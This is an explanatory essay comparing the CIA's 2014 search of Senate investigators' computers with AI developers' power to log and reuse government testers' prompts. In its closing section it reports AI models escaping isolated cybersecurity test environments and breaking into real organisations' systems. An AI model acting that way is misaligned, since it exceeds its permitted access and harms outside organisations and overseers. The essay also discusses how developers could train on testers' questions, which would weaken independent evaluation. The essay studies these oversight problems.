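# How overseen institutions monitor their overseers, from the CIA's 2014 search of Senate computers to AI testing

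## Why overseers work on computers owned by those they oversee

Some institutions that need outside checking hold material they will not let outsiders take away. An intelligence agency will not send classified cables to an office it does not control. An AI developer will not send out the weights of an unreleased model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who copied them would have the product. So the overseer, the body that does the checking, usually works on the overseen institution's computers. Because the institution runs those computers, it can record what the overseer does on them.

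Senate investigators' work on CIA computers led to a public dispute in 2014, after CIA staff searched a drive the investigators were using for their report on the agency's use of torture. Government bodies that test AI models can be in a similar position, since their test questions may run on the developer's servers.

### The bodies that do the checking

The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (the committee) oversees the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies. For the torture report, its staff read CIA documents on RDINet, a computer network the agency ran.

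Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful AI models before their release, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It cannot compel a company to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the arrangement depends on developers' goodwill. They cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a December 2026 release from 10 Downing Street, the Prime Minister was still offering companies the institute's help with evaluation,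 which they had no duty to accept.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. CBS News' *White House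 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents from them and, if those fall short, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers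 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Legal power has not brought quick access, though. The EU needed months to gain access to test Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The unit that would carry out evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

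UK AISI and CAISI are the main government testers. The term "external evaluators" covers them as well as the private firms and nonprofits that test developers' models. Nearly all external evaluators work with the developer's consent, which probably gives them less bargaining power over what the developer may record.

### Why the model stays on the developer's servers

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model before the public can use it, when the developer normally has the only copies. A tester can run an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, on its own hardware with nobody watching. CAISSI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. To test an unreleased closed model, the tester needs the developer's help, usually given through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program elsewhere send text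 to the model and get text back.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access to a model by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and sees only the outputs, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited access to the model's internals. The tester might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or might fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access extends to the model's full internal states and training signals.

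Testers with deeper access to a model may still have to work on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer even white-box tools through an API, so that the weights never leave its machines. They recommend this because an evaluator with a close enough view could reconstruct parts of the model. Deeper access may even increase how much the tester reveals to the developer, since fine-tuning a model over an API requires the tester to upload its own data set to the developer's storage.

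The agreements that CAISSI, under its old name, signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 may be exceptions. They support testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model might then run on government machines, but the announcement gives no details about where the model would be hosted or who would hold the records.

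### The path of one test question

A question from a chemistry test, for example, starts in a file on the tester's machine. A testing program (UK AISI wrote a widely used one, Inspect) reads the question, adds instructions and settings, attaches a key that identifies the tester's account, encrypts everything and sends it to the developer. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the message on the way, but the developer can still read it because the developer's server has to decrypt it to check the key and pass the text on.

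That server often records each request it handles, which creates a copy. The request may then go through a safety classifier, a smaller program that screens for dangerous requests and may save the ones it flags. Testers sometimes have the classifiers switched off to see what the model can do without them. The request then reaches the machine that runs the model and stays in its memory while the model computes a reply. Some systems keep the processed text for a while so that they don't have to process it again if another request begins with the same words. If something crashes, the error report may also contain the text. The reply returns by the same route, perhaps through another classifier, and the tester's program stores and grades it.

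A log is a stored record of what a user did on a system, which here means the prompts sent and the answers received. Retention means keeping that record for any length of time. On ordinary hardware, the developer's machines have to hold a prompt in readable form while they process it. Data may remain afterwards because the developer chose to keep it, or because engineers set up error reports and backups without considering government testers.

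Deleting the text of a query leaves its metadata, which can include the time, the account, the network address, the model version, the lengths of the question and reply, the number of repetitions and any errors. A developer needs much of this for routine tasks such as billing and preventing one customer from overloading the servers. DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI, has 600 questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. If a tester put each question to a model ten times, the developer could delete all the text and still have 6,000 records, each with the time and the lengths of the question and reply.

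Some tests send the developer much more than questions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes tests of agents, in which the model works through a task in many steps with software tools. The tools may run on the tester's computers, but the model needs the result of each step to choose the next, so the developer's server receives something close to a running transcript of the test. The same post describes using language models to grade answers against marking schemes written by experts. If a tester also runs the grading model on a company's servers, that company receives the marking scheme along with the answers.

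These arrangements make copying possible, but they are not evidence that any particular developer stores a government tester's prompts, let alone that anyone there reads them.

When an investigator searches a document network such as RDINet, a log can record the search terms, the results and the files opened. The network's owner could use that log to work out which subjects the investigator is pursuing. If the investigator's notes and drafts are on the same network, the owner may be able to reach those too, even without a log. An AI tester is better protected in that respect, because it can keep notes and scores on its own machines. But a prompt reveals more than a search term does, because the prompt is the test itself. The developer can also train a model on the prompt and so change the thing being tested, whereas the CIA could not change the past events recorded in its documents, whatever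 it learned about a search.

### Collecting, keeping, reading and using

Arguments about monitoring often conflate four things an overseen institution can do. It collects a log when its system records what the user did. It keeps the log for some period. It reads the log when an employee, or a program acting for one, examines the entries. It uses the log when it acts on what it found. For example, a developer might train its next model on the questions, or an agency might draft its rebuttal before the critical report appears. These acts can happen in a different order, and some may not happen at all. A safety classifier reads a prompt as it arrives, even on a system that stores nothing, and a company may keep a year of logs without reading them.

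The case for logging what testers do is mostly about security. NIST noted in May 2026 that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An account with access to such a model would be worth stealing. If someone stole a tester's key, the log might be the only way to discover the theft and establish what the thief had done. Charnock and colleagues count audit trails (records of who connected to a server and what they did) among the safeguards that could let companies give evaluators more access. An agency whose network holds classified documents can make the same argument.

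But the argument weakens with each further use of the log. It supports keeping the log for as long as an investigation of a breach might need it, and letting security staff read it when something looks wrong. It would be hard to use the same argument to justify a product team browsing the questions, and harder still to justify training on them. So an institution can consistently defend collecting a log while conceding that it should not use the contents to do better in the next inspection.

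Barring developers from all use of what they learn from testing would go too far, because testers want them to act on some findings. The AI Security Institute gave the example of a company that strengthens its safeguards after feedback on specific attacks. It also wanted to work out how much to tell companies so that they could make such repairs without learning its full testing methodology. The disagreement seems to be over who decides what the institution learns. An overseer that reports a weakness chooses what to disclose, and an institution that takes the same information from its own logs removes that choice. The overseer will also struggle to tell whether the institution relied on the report or the logs. The institution can use logs kept for security for other purposes, and the overseer normally cannot see who opens them.

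Two questions remain: whether the overseen institution has a right to watch its overseer at work, and whether watching helps it prepare for later oversight. These are separate questions, because an institution can learn a great deal from watching even when it has no right to watch. The right to watch depends on law, agreement and fairness. Whether watching helps is a factual question, and the answer depends largely on whether the overseer will ask the same thing again.

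AI testers often reuse their tests. Access before a model's release can be very short, which leaves little time to write new ones. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In an early post, UK AISI said that it finished designing its tests before access began and periodically ran its test suites on publicly available models for comparison. Scale AI kept DualChem's questions private so that models would not have seen them, then ran roughly 30 models through the test. If a model ran only on its developer's servers, Scale AI had to send the questions there. A legislative inquiry into past events is less likely to repeat its searches, but its report and hearings usually come long after them, and an agency that knew what the investigators had looked for could use that time to prepare its answers.

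## The CIA's search of the Senate committee's drive

Most of the public record of the search comes from two CIA reports, which reach different conclusions about who was to blame. The CIA's Office of Inspector General, then led by David Buckley, investigates misconduct by agency staff. Its report, *Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014), concluded that five employees had acted improperly (SSCI stands for Senate Select Committee on Intelligence). John Brennan, the CIA's director, then appointed a board to review the same events, and its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) cleared all five.

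### The terms of 2009

On 26 March 2009 the committee told CIA director Leon Panetta that it would investigate how the agency had run its detention and interrogation programme. The committee usually did such work in its own secure rooms in a Senate office building. Panetta wanted this investigation done on CIA premises, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, which drew on more than 300 pages of CIA records that its reporters had sued for. The documents to be reviewed identified officers, secret prison sites and the countries that had helped the agency.

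The CIA and the committee never signed a full agreement, only an exchange of letters. An unsigned memorandum of 28 May 2009 set out conditions, including that committee staff would write and store all their notes and drafts on a CIA network. In a letter of 2 June, the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, and its vice chair, Kit Bond, asked for a stand-alone computer system with a drive that only committee members and staff could use. CIA technicians could enter the system to maintain it, but they could not copy or share its contents unless the committee agreed.

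Panetta replied on 4 June. He accepted that only CIA technicians would have access to the "walled-off" drive unless the committee or its staff authorised further access. He added that CIA staff would need to enter the rest of the network to load and redact documents, and that staff on both sides could settle any remaining security concerns. On 12 June he wrote again that the two sides had agreed on operating procedures, though neither the inspector general nor the board could find a signed version.

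Each time they logged in, the committee's staff also had to click "OK" on a warning that their use of the system might be monitored and that they had "no expectation of privacy". The CIA ran the same security monitoring on the committee's part of RDINet as on its other networks, and the software saved nearly every computer event there.

It is much less clear that the committee understood this. The CIA board found no record that anyone had given staff the security briefings both sides had agreed to, and it conceded that staff might not have known everything the standard monitoring captured. Senator Feinstein's office said in its 2015 rebuttal that, after months of negotiation, the CIA had acknowledged that it would not be able to monitor the committee's computers electronically, and that a login-screen warning could not change a signed agreement.

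The passages of the letters that both sides cite limit who may enter the drive but do not mention logs. Still, the committee's condition that technicians not pass on information from the system would seem to bar them from giving an investigator a log of what the staff had been reading. Neither side appears to have raised the point in 2009.

The committee's drive was also less isolated than the letters implied, because its privacy depended on settings that the CIA controlled. The board acknowledged that the CIA had not built a separate network, because a shared one made it easier to pass documents to the committee. Both sides used a common database, with permissions that determined which documents each user could open, and the CIA's technicians could see all of it. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute who examined some of the records for VICE News,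 described the system as one big file server with different access rights for different users.

The CIA had agreed to check staff notes leaving the building only if they contained the most sensitive details, such as officers' names. Within months, by September 2009, it was asking to review all of them. The committee refused, saying its staff had to be able to write about strategy without showing it to the executive branch.

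### The documents removed in 2010

In February and May 2010 the CIA took documents back from the committee's side of the network. The board discussed only the May removal, which involved 926 documents. The CIA said it had mixed them in with the committee's material by mistake, before anyone had checked whether the White House could withhold them from Congress under executive privilege.

A committee staffer objected that documents belonged to the committee once the CIA had made them available, even by accident, and that the agency should not search or alter the committee's side on its own initiative. The CIA declined to return the documents until the White House had reviewed them. It then returned most of them and withheld those the White House considered privileged. Feinstein complained to the White House, which agreed that the CIA should have given notice and that such removals should not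 happen again.

Both sides later used this episode as evidence. The board argued that the episode had shown the committee that the CIA considered itself free to search the committee's side for its own documents. Senator Feinstein's office called that absurd, since apologies and a promise to stop had followed. Her office seems to have the stronger argument, because such a promise is poor evidence that the CIA had permission to search.

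The board had stronger examples, such as a January 2011 request in which a staffer asked the CIA to look on the committee's side for cables that seemed to be missing. Such requests were consistent with the letters, which let the committee authorise access. But according to CIA emails from June 2010, agency staff also checked electronically when the White House asked whether the committee already had a particular document. One of the agency's lawyers wanted to continue these checks, and according to another email, they should go no further than finding out whether a document was there. It isn't clear that the committee knew about the checks.

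The CIA had also acted on its monitoring before 2014. In December 2009 it detected something in the activity of a member of the committee's team, who later had to leave. The CIA has redacted what it detected. The board took this as a sign that staff knew the CIA was watching the network. The board called the person a committee staffer, while Feinstein's office said the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had lent the person to the committee. Either way, some people on the committee's side probably had reason to know that the CIA kept records of what they did.

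### The Panetta Review and the faulty search tool

Panetta asked for summaries of the documents his staff were preparing for the committee, and these became known as the Panetta Review. The CIA marked them as internal and privileged, and maintained that they fell outside the material it had agreed to provide. The CIA Office of Inspector General wrote that the agency stopped producing them in early 2010, when the Justice Department began an inquiry into the same programme. But officials told VICE News that the agency stopped because the reviewers kept finding contradictions between the CIA's records and what it had told Congress about the value of torture.

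According to officials who spoke to VICE News, Daniel Jones, the main author of the committee's report, ran a keyword search at the CIA facility on 9 November 2010 that turned up the summaries. Jones made copies and shared them with four colleagues, and a printed copy went into the committee's safe in the Senate. Staff did not tell the CIA because they feared it would destroy the documents or cut off access to them, as it had with others.

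The search tool was a Google appliance, a machine that indexes an organisation's private files so that people can search them. The CIA's contractor had installed it at the request of committee staff. It was supposed to return only documents that the user had permission to see. According to the inspector general's report, as VICE News quotes it, the tool did not enforce those permissions from its installation in November 2009 until the CIA corrected the settings in April 2013. (The board put the installation in 2010.) A search by a committee staffer could therefore return documents from the CIA's side.

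In 2014 the CIA suggested to the Justice Department that committee staff had exploited a software vulnerability, using a search apparently designed to reach a part of the system that was closed to them. According to the board's report, a contractor's employee thought somebody had gone directly to the folder holding the summaries and copied them, though he did not know how that person had found it. Senator Feinstein's office said that the inspector general had examined this claim and found it inaccurate. Feinstein had also raised the possibility that a whistleblower had put the documents there. A CIA contractor who looked for signs of a leak found none and suspected the search tool.

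The faulty tool is the best explanation of how the summaries reached the committee. PBS also reported in 2014 that several officials blamed a glitch. A staffer could have come across the fault through an ordinary search, without any technical skill. The staff's beliefs at the time are harder to establish. Officials told VICE News that Jones did not know the documents were off limits, and that the CIA had already provided thousands of other documents with the same markings. The staff's decision to keep quiet suggests that they expected the CIA to want the summaries back, but it does not show that they had broken in to get them.

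The same fault also put the committee's work at risk. On 1 November 2012 a committee staffer told the CIA that the tool was indexing the majority staff's work on a shared drive, and asked the agency to stop it. Just Security's *Torture and the CIA's Unaccountability Boards*, which quotes this from the inspector general's report, adds that the CIA did nothing for months. If the tool ignored permissions on the committee's files as well as the CIA's, a CIA employee could have searched for a prisoner's name and found a draft of the Senate's report, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

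The CIA corrected the settings only after staff asked for detainee videos they had seen listed in a spreadsheet. A CIA employee recognised the spreadsheet as part of the Panetta Review. A CIA lawyer later told the board that staff had agreed to destroy their copy. Just Security treats the November 2012 notice as a sign of the staff's innocence, because people secretly exploiting a flaw would be unlikely to report it. This argument has some force, but the staffer complained about the exposure of the committee's files, not about access to the CIA's. By April 2013 the CIA knew that its tool could show staff restricted documents, so it had an innocent explanation for the staff's access nine months before it searched their drive.

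### From 9 to 17 January 2014

The committee approved its report in December 2012. In June 2013 Brennan delivered the CIA's response, which rejected many of the committee's conclusions. On 26 November 2013 Feinstein wrote to him asking for the Panetta Review, which she noted had reached conclusions similar to the committee's. The CIA answered on 8 January 2014, the day after White House lawyers confirmed that the review's summaries were privileged.

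By then a lawyer in the CIA's general counsel's office suspected that the committee already had the summaries. The reasons included Feinstein's letter, passages in the committee's draft that the lawyer thought resembled the summaries, and a staffer's remark about having "seen the real response". Feinstein's office denied that the draft borrowed any language, and said that the CIA could not identify the passages when staff asked. The same lawyer had presented the CIA's response to the committee in 2013. Feinstein's office considered this a potential conflict of interest, because the summaries contradicted that response.

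When analysts examined the CIA's monitoring data that January, they could name the staffer who had first opened the summaries and trace how copies had spread from 9 November 2010 onwards. The agency had held this evidence for three years without anyone noticing it, and became suspicious only when the committee all but told it.

On 9 January, the general counsel's office directed a CIA technician to search RDINet for files with the summaries' abbreviations in their names. The technician found none in the database that the CIA had opened to the committee. The technician then searched the whole network with an administrator's permissions and found copies on the CIA's side, as expected, and also on the majority staff's drive. On 10 January, technicians took screenshots of the folder on the staff's drive and showed the lawyer how a staffer could have found the documents. According to the inspector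 general's report, quoted by Just Security, they set up a dummy account with a staffer's permissions, ran searches from it and opened some of the documents.

The inspector general counted three times between 9 and 12 January when technicians used their administrator rights to enter the drive. The exact days are uncertain, since one participant remembered the searches happening between the 6th and the 8th. The board also described three "looks", but its first look covered the first searches of the drive, and the other two covered later work on monitoring data. It found no evidence that anyone had opened the staff's own emails or drafts during the first look.

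The lawyers also asked the agency's monitoring team for data it had already collected, so nobody had to enter the drive to get it. The inspector general dates this request to the 9th, but the earliest email the board cites is from the 10th. The lawyers wanted to know who had opened the folder between 2009 and the end of 2013, and in a follow-up they asked whether staff could have taken the documents away on paper.

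The lawyer who sent the request tried to limit the search to that one folder on the staff's drive, apparently because the staff's work was sensitive. An email on 13 January warned that this was "not a fishing expedition". In a memorandum quoted by Just Security, the lawyer argued against informing the Senate because staff might have committed a crime and could "get their story straight" before anyone interviewed them.

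Who authorised the searches remains in dispute. The lawyers told the monitoring team that the request came from Brennan, but the CIA Office of Inspector General found no evidence that he had ordered it or knew of it when the lawyers made it. One of the lawyers recalled three conversations with Brennan between 10 and 13 January, and claimed that in one of them Brennan said to use "whatever means necessary". Brennan told the inspector general that he had never used those words. He said he had wanted to know how the documents got there but had not told anyone to review the committee's systems. The board called this a misunderstanding. It also recorded that senior officials discussed the searches on the morning of 14 January and that none objected.

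That evening Brennan learned what the monitoring team was doing and ordered it to stop. On 15 January he told Feinstein and Saxby Chambliss, the committee's vice chair, that their staff had improperly obtained CIA documents. He proposed that the agency and the committee examine the computers together, but Feinstein declined. In a letter of 17 January she asked him to suspend any investigation and promised that her staff would stay off the computers too.

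The CIA's Office of Security, which had been preparing for the joint examination, nevertheless went ahead alone. A unit called the Cyber Blue Team ran a keyword search across all the majority staff's emails on RDINet and reviewed some of them. Its report included emails between staffers that it had reconstructed, at least partly from data the monitoring team had gathered. The board said that the office had first ordered a full examination of the committee's systems, but cancelled it before the team entered the committee's side and told the team to use only monitoring data. If that is right, the CIA obtained its overseers' private messages from that data without opening their drive.

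The official accounts disagree on whether the Office of Security knew that Brennan had ordered a halt. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), a one-page version for the public, states that the Office of Security was "unaware" of the halt. The full report states that the office knew the committee had pulled out, asked Brennan's office to approve a review by the CIA alone, and started without waiting for the answer. The board, citing the same report, wrote that the officer who ordered the review thought the halt applied to the joint examination and not to an internal review of data the agency already held. If so, the office knew of the halt and could have asked what it covered before going ahead.

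### The crimes report and the public quarrel

On 23 January Feinstein wrote to Brennan that the search might have violated the separation of powers and federal law, and sent him 12 questions. Brennan replied on 27 January that the logs did not show the CIA providing the summaries to the committee, but he did not mention the fault in the search tool. Buckley opened his investigation on 30 January. His office referred the conduct of CIA staff to the Justice Department as a possible violation of wiretapping and computer fraud laws. Both of the office's reports date the referral to 30 January, but the board dated it to 3 February.

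On 7 February Robert Eatinger, the CIA's acting general counsel, in turn referred committee staff to the Justice Department. He filed a crimes report, which an intelligence agency must do when it learns of a possible federal crime. He wrote that the staff might have broken the computer fraud law by exploiting a software vulnerability to obtain the summaries. Eatinger had been a lawyer in the CIA's counterterrorism centre during the torture programme, and Feinstein said that the committee's report named him 1,600 times.

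The inspector general found no factual basis for the allegation. He said the two lawyers behind the January searches gave inaccurate information to the Office of Security, which passed it to Eatinger. The Cyber Blue Team's results did not support the allegation. The board disagreed about the allegation's source and said the team had supplied the facts. But as Senator Feinstein's office pointed out, the board never disputed that the information was false. It decided only that the five people under review had not provided it, and did not try to find out who had.

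The referral to prosecutors was the most serious use the CIA made of what it found. The technicians' searches and the monitoring data had confirmed that committee staff had the summaries. The agency then added an unsupported theory about how the staff got them, and asked prosecutors to consider charges against people who were about to publish a report on its conduct.

After newspapers began to report the dispute, Feinstein described it on the Senate floor on 11 March. She accused the CIA of searching the committee's computers and trying to intimidate the committee's staff. She denied that the staff had hacked into anything and said they had found the summaries with the search tool the CIA had given them.

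Brennan responded within hours at the Council on Foreign Relations. He denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers, saying "nothing could be further from the truth", according to a transcript published by Truthout. But according to VICE News, he had told Feinstein and Chambliss in January that CIA personnel had searched the drive. He may have been objecting to the word "hacking", since the network belonged to the CIA, but his denial gave the public the impression that no search had taken place.

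Two days later the committee voted unanimously to put 14 questions to Brennan, including who had authorised the search and on what legal basis. He deferred his answers until the investigations had ended. The Senate's majority leader, Harry Reid, asked the chamber's Sergeant-at-Arms to examine the computers and find out how the summaries had reached the committee. Reid and Brennan agreed in the spring that the Sergeant-at-Arms would not investigate CIA personnel and the inspector general would not investigate Senate staff. The Sergeant-at-Arms's inquiry was the only official one that could have tested the staff's account from the Senate's side, and the Senate had not published its results when VICE News wrote about the affair in 2015.

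### The inspector general's findings

Buckley delivered his report to Brennan on 18 July 2014. He found that two lawyers and three technicians had improperly entered the majority staff's drive, or had caused others to. In his view, the 2009 letters had created a "common understanding" that only technicians could enter it, and only to run the network. He also found that the three technicians had lacked candour because they did not mention, in their first interviews, the searches they had carried out for the lawyers. In his covering memorandum, he wrote that Brennan had neither authorised the access nor known its extent.

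Buckley examined only the CIA's conduct, not that of committee staff, so his rejection of the crimes report does not clear them. It means that the CIA had no evidence for what it told prosecutors, which was still a severe verdict for an internal inquiry. The legal commentator Benjamin Wittes had stayed out of the argument because he could not tell what had happened. After reading the public summary, Wittes (2014) called it "an ugly picture" in *On the CIA Inspector General's Findings*.

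The Justice Department declined to prosecute anyone, but sources give different dates for its decision. According to a footnote in the inspector general's full report, the department told him in April 2014 that it had completed its review and had no interest in prosecuting. His public summary and the board both give the date as 8 July. In a letter of that date quoted by VICE News, department lawyers told the CIA's general counsel that there was "insufficient basis" to open a criminal investigation of the five employees. The department probably gave the inspector general an informal answer in April and a formal one in July, though the footnote could be wrong. The department also declined to investigate the committee's staff.

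On 28 July Brennan drafted a letter of apology to Feinstein and Chambliss. It acknowledged that CIA officers had entered the drive improperly and that this was inconsistent with the common understanding of 2009. He never signed or sent it. He apologised to the two senators in person instead, and on 1 August he sent them a letter that announced an accountability board but contained no apology. The draft became public only because the CIA mistakenly released it to VICE News. It contradicts the agency's subsequent defence of the searches, which was that no such understanding had existed.

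### The accountability board

Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator who had once sat on the committee, chaired the five-member board. The others were Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, and three senior CIA officers, one of them a lawyer from the same general counsel's office as the two lawyers under review, according to VICE News. Feinstein's office noted that Bauer, as White House counsel, had met her in May 2010 to deal with the removal of the documents. Brennan stepped aside from the decision about individuals and left it to his deputy, Avril Haines.

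Bayh and Bauer briefed the committee's leaders on 14 January 2015, and the CIA published the board's report within hours. The board recommended no discipline for any of the five. It rejected the inspector general's reading of the 2009 letters. The board said the CIA and the committee had informally understood that the CIA would protect the staff's work, but had never agreed on what to do about a suspected security breach. It therefore asked whether a reasonable person could have acted as the five did, and decided that the lawyers had tried to protect both the network and the committee's work.

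That reasoning is weak in one respect, because Panetta's letter of 4 June 2009 did provide for security concerns, by leaving them to the staff of both sides. The procedure was thin, but it was enough for a CIA lawyer to know to telephone the committee. The board thought it reasonable to confirm the breach first, because a false accusation would have embarrassed the agency and damaged its relations with the Senate. But the agency could have asked the committee a question without accusing it, and it already knew about the faulty search tool.

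The board was more persuasive about the technicians' candour. Investigators kept no transcript of the interviews and deliberately asked general questions. The first interviews were brief and mostly about other technical matters. The lawyers had also been open about ordering the searches, so the technicians had little reason to hide them. These points make the inspector general's finding hard to verify, though they don't show that the technicians were forthcoming.

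In a statement published by the CIA (2015), Bayh, a member of the board, called the access to five staff emails during the Office of Security's review "clearly inappropriate". He said the access was a mistake made without bad faith and that none of the five employees was responsible for it. He did not apply the phrase to the searches of the drive between 9 and 12 January, which the board considered reasonable.

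Feinstein rejected that account. NHPR's *CIA Report* (2015) reported her view that the breach had violated the Constitution. Her office later published a list of 15 errors and omissions in the board's report. It objected especially to the board's emphasis on five short emails, when the CIA had run a keyword search across every email of the majority staff. The board counted the emails that CIA staff read, while Feinstein counted all those they searched. Her count seems the better measure of the intrusion, because a search can reveal whether the staff had discussed a subject even if nobody opens the results.

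Buckley left the CIA at the end of January. According to *The CIA's Watchdog Is Resigning After Revealing Spies Hacked the Senate* (Volz, 2015), the agency said he was moving to the private sector. The CIA also said his departure was planned beforehand and unrelated to the investigation.

### What changed afterwards

The board made six recommendations, and the CIA accepted them. The most important was that, for any future network the agency shares with another branch of government, a formal written agreement should settle before work begins who may enter the network and for what purposes, including security investigations. The board wanted each party to sign off on subjects including ownership, monitoring and incident reporting. It also recommended that such networks be reviewed quarterly and that no officer both run a programme and supervise its legality, as the lawyer in charge of RDINet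 had. The agency was to consult its congressional affairs office in any similar case.

The recommendations would have removed much of the ambiguity that the CIA's defence relied on. However, they were internal commitments that a later director could abandon, and they did not set the terms of an agreement. An agreement that let the agency read all of its overseers' searches would satisfy the recommendations if both sides signed it.

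No law or signed protocol appears to have followed in 2015. The CIA lawyer had justified the search by citing the National Security Act's duty to protect intelligence sources and methods. Just Security urged Congress to amend the act but expected little progress soon because the committee's new chair was hostile to oversight. In mid-2015, Senators Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mazie Hirono asked Brennan to admit that the search had violated the separation of powers and to promise that it would not happen again. About two months later, Wyden's office told VICE News that Brennan had not replied.

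## The case for monitoring by the institution that owns the system

The CIA defended its January 2014 search mostly by citing its duty to protect secrets. AI developers can make the same argument for monitoring the accounts they give to testers, and they have two more that the CIA lacked. First, some tests of AI models are dangerous enough that somebody has to watch them as they run. Second, a developer cannot repair a weakness, or point out a broken test, without seeing it.

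### The duty to protect secrets

RDINet gave committee staff access to millions of unredacted CIA documents. If one had reached a newspaper or a foreign government, the agency would have had to find out how. The CIA's accountability board based its case on that responsibility. It cited the National Security Act and a 1999 intelligence directive on computer systems that hold highly classified material. The directive called for safeguards that make individuals accountable for their actions and restrict information to its authorised purpose. It also classed accidental disclosure as a security incident, so the agency could have grounds to investigate even when nobody meant harm.

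An agency can hardly hold users to account without a log that names each one, and it makes little difference who they work for. A congressional investigator can lose a printout, and a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit an investigator. The committee would presumably have wanted to know if either had happened.

The same reasoning makes it awkward for the CIA to need the committee's consent before examining any record of what the staff had done, because asking might warn the people it suspected. Logs can also clear people. The contractor who looked for a leaker in January 2014 used only data the CIA had already collected, and from it he came to suspect the search tool instead.

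The monitoring had sometimes worked as its defenders would want. In May 2010 it detected a committee staffer trying to get around a block on printing a sensitive document. The CIA's team raised this with the staff and reminded them to protect such documents, and the matter apparently ended there.

The board also cited the login warning to dispute the inspector general's referral to the Justice Department, because the federal wiretapping law does not apply when one party to a communication has consented to its interception. The point seems to have mattered outside the CIA too. An unnamed Senate aide told PBS that one reason nobody faced charges was that the computers were on a CIA network subject to monitoring.

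### A general warning and a specific promise

Buckley, the CIA's inspector general, knew about the warning and still found the searches improper. The executive summary of his office's 2014 report, *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet*, mentions the warning directly after the 2009 "common understanding," which allowed access only for network administration.

Buckley's argument seems stronger. The warning was standard, while the promise about the drive was made to particular people after weeks of correspondence. The two are also compatible, since the CIA could record activity on the network and still have no right to search the drive.

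Ownership of the machines does not settle whether the CIA could search them either. The board noted that none of the equipment belonged to the Senate or stood on Senate property. But it also quoted an undated set of procedures under which everything the staff wrote on the drive belonged to the committee, which would keep sole control of it even after the review ended. Similarly, a bank owns its vault, but its employees may not read the papers in a customer's deposit box. The login warning gives the CIA only limited support, because it described the information on the system as the property of the US government, which includes the Senate.

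The board conceded that staff had consented to CIA access only for some purposes, which did not include examining their work. It therefore defended the January searches by saying that the CIA had been looking for its own documents. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because the agency's monitoring had already collected the material it had promised to leave alone by the time anyone had a suspicion to investigate. The agency could keep its promise only by controlling who opened the log and what they searched for.

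Buckley's investigators also objected that the two lawyers and three technicians who did the searching did not belong to any office with authority to investigate. Buckley thought the lawyers should have taken their suspicion to the Office of Security. The board replied that this could have caused as much controversy or more. That reply has some merit, since the Office of Security later searched all the majority staff's emails.

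Before opening the drive, the CIA would have done better to approach Senator Feinstein or the committee's own security officer, who later told the agency that she had withdrawn from the joint examination. Either could have agreed to a narrow search without alerting the staffers under suspicion. This would have been slower, and the committee might have refused, but the CIA had no sign that the documents were about to leave the building.

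For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to a leaked cable is an access key stolen from a tester. The developer could often detect the theft from metadata alone, for example if the account connected from an unfamiliar address or sent far more requests than usual. It would need to read the prompts only to learn what the thief had obtained from the model. By then it could call the tester, who could identify the genuine requests and would have good reason to help.

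### Models that broke into real organisations

The safety argument became much stronger in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

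The company reviewed 141,006 runs, each of which was one attempt by a model at a cybersecurity test. In six runs, which the company grouped into three incidents, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by an outside firm called Irregular, was connected to the internet.

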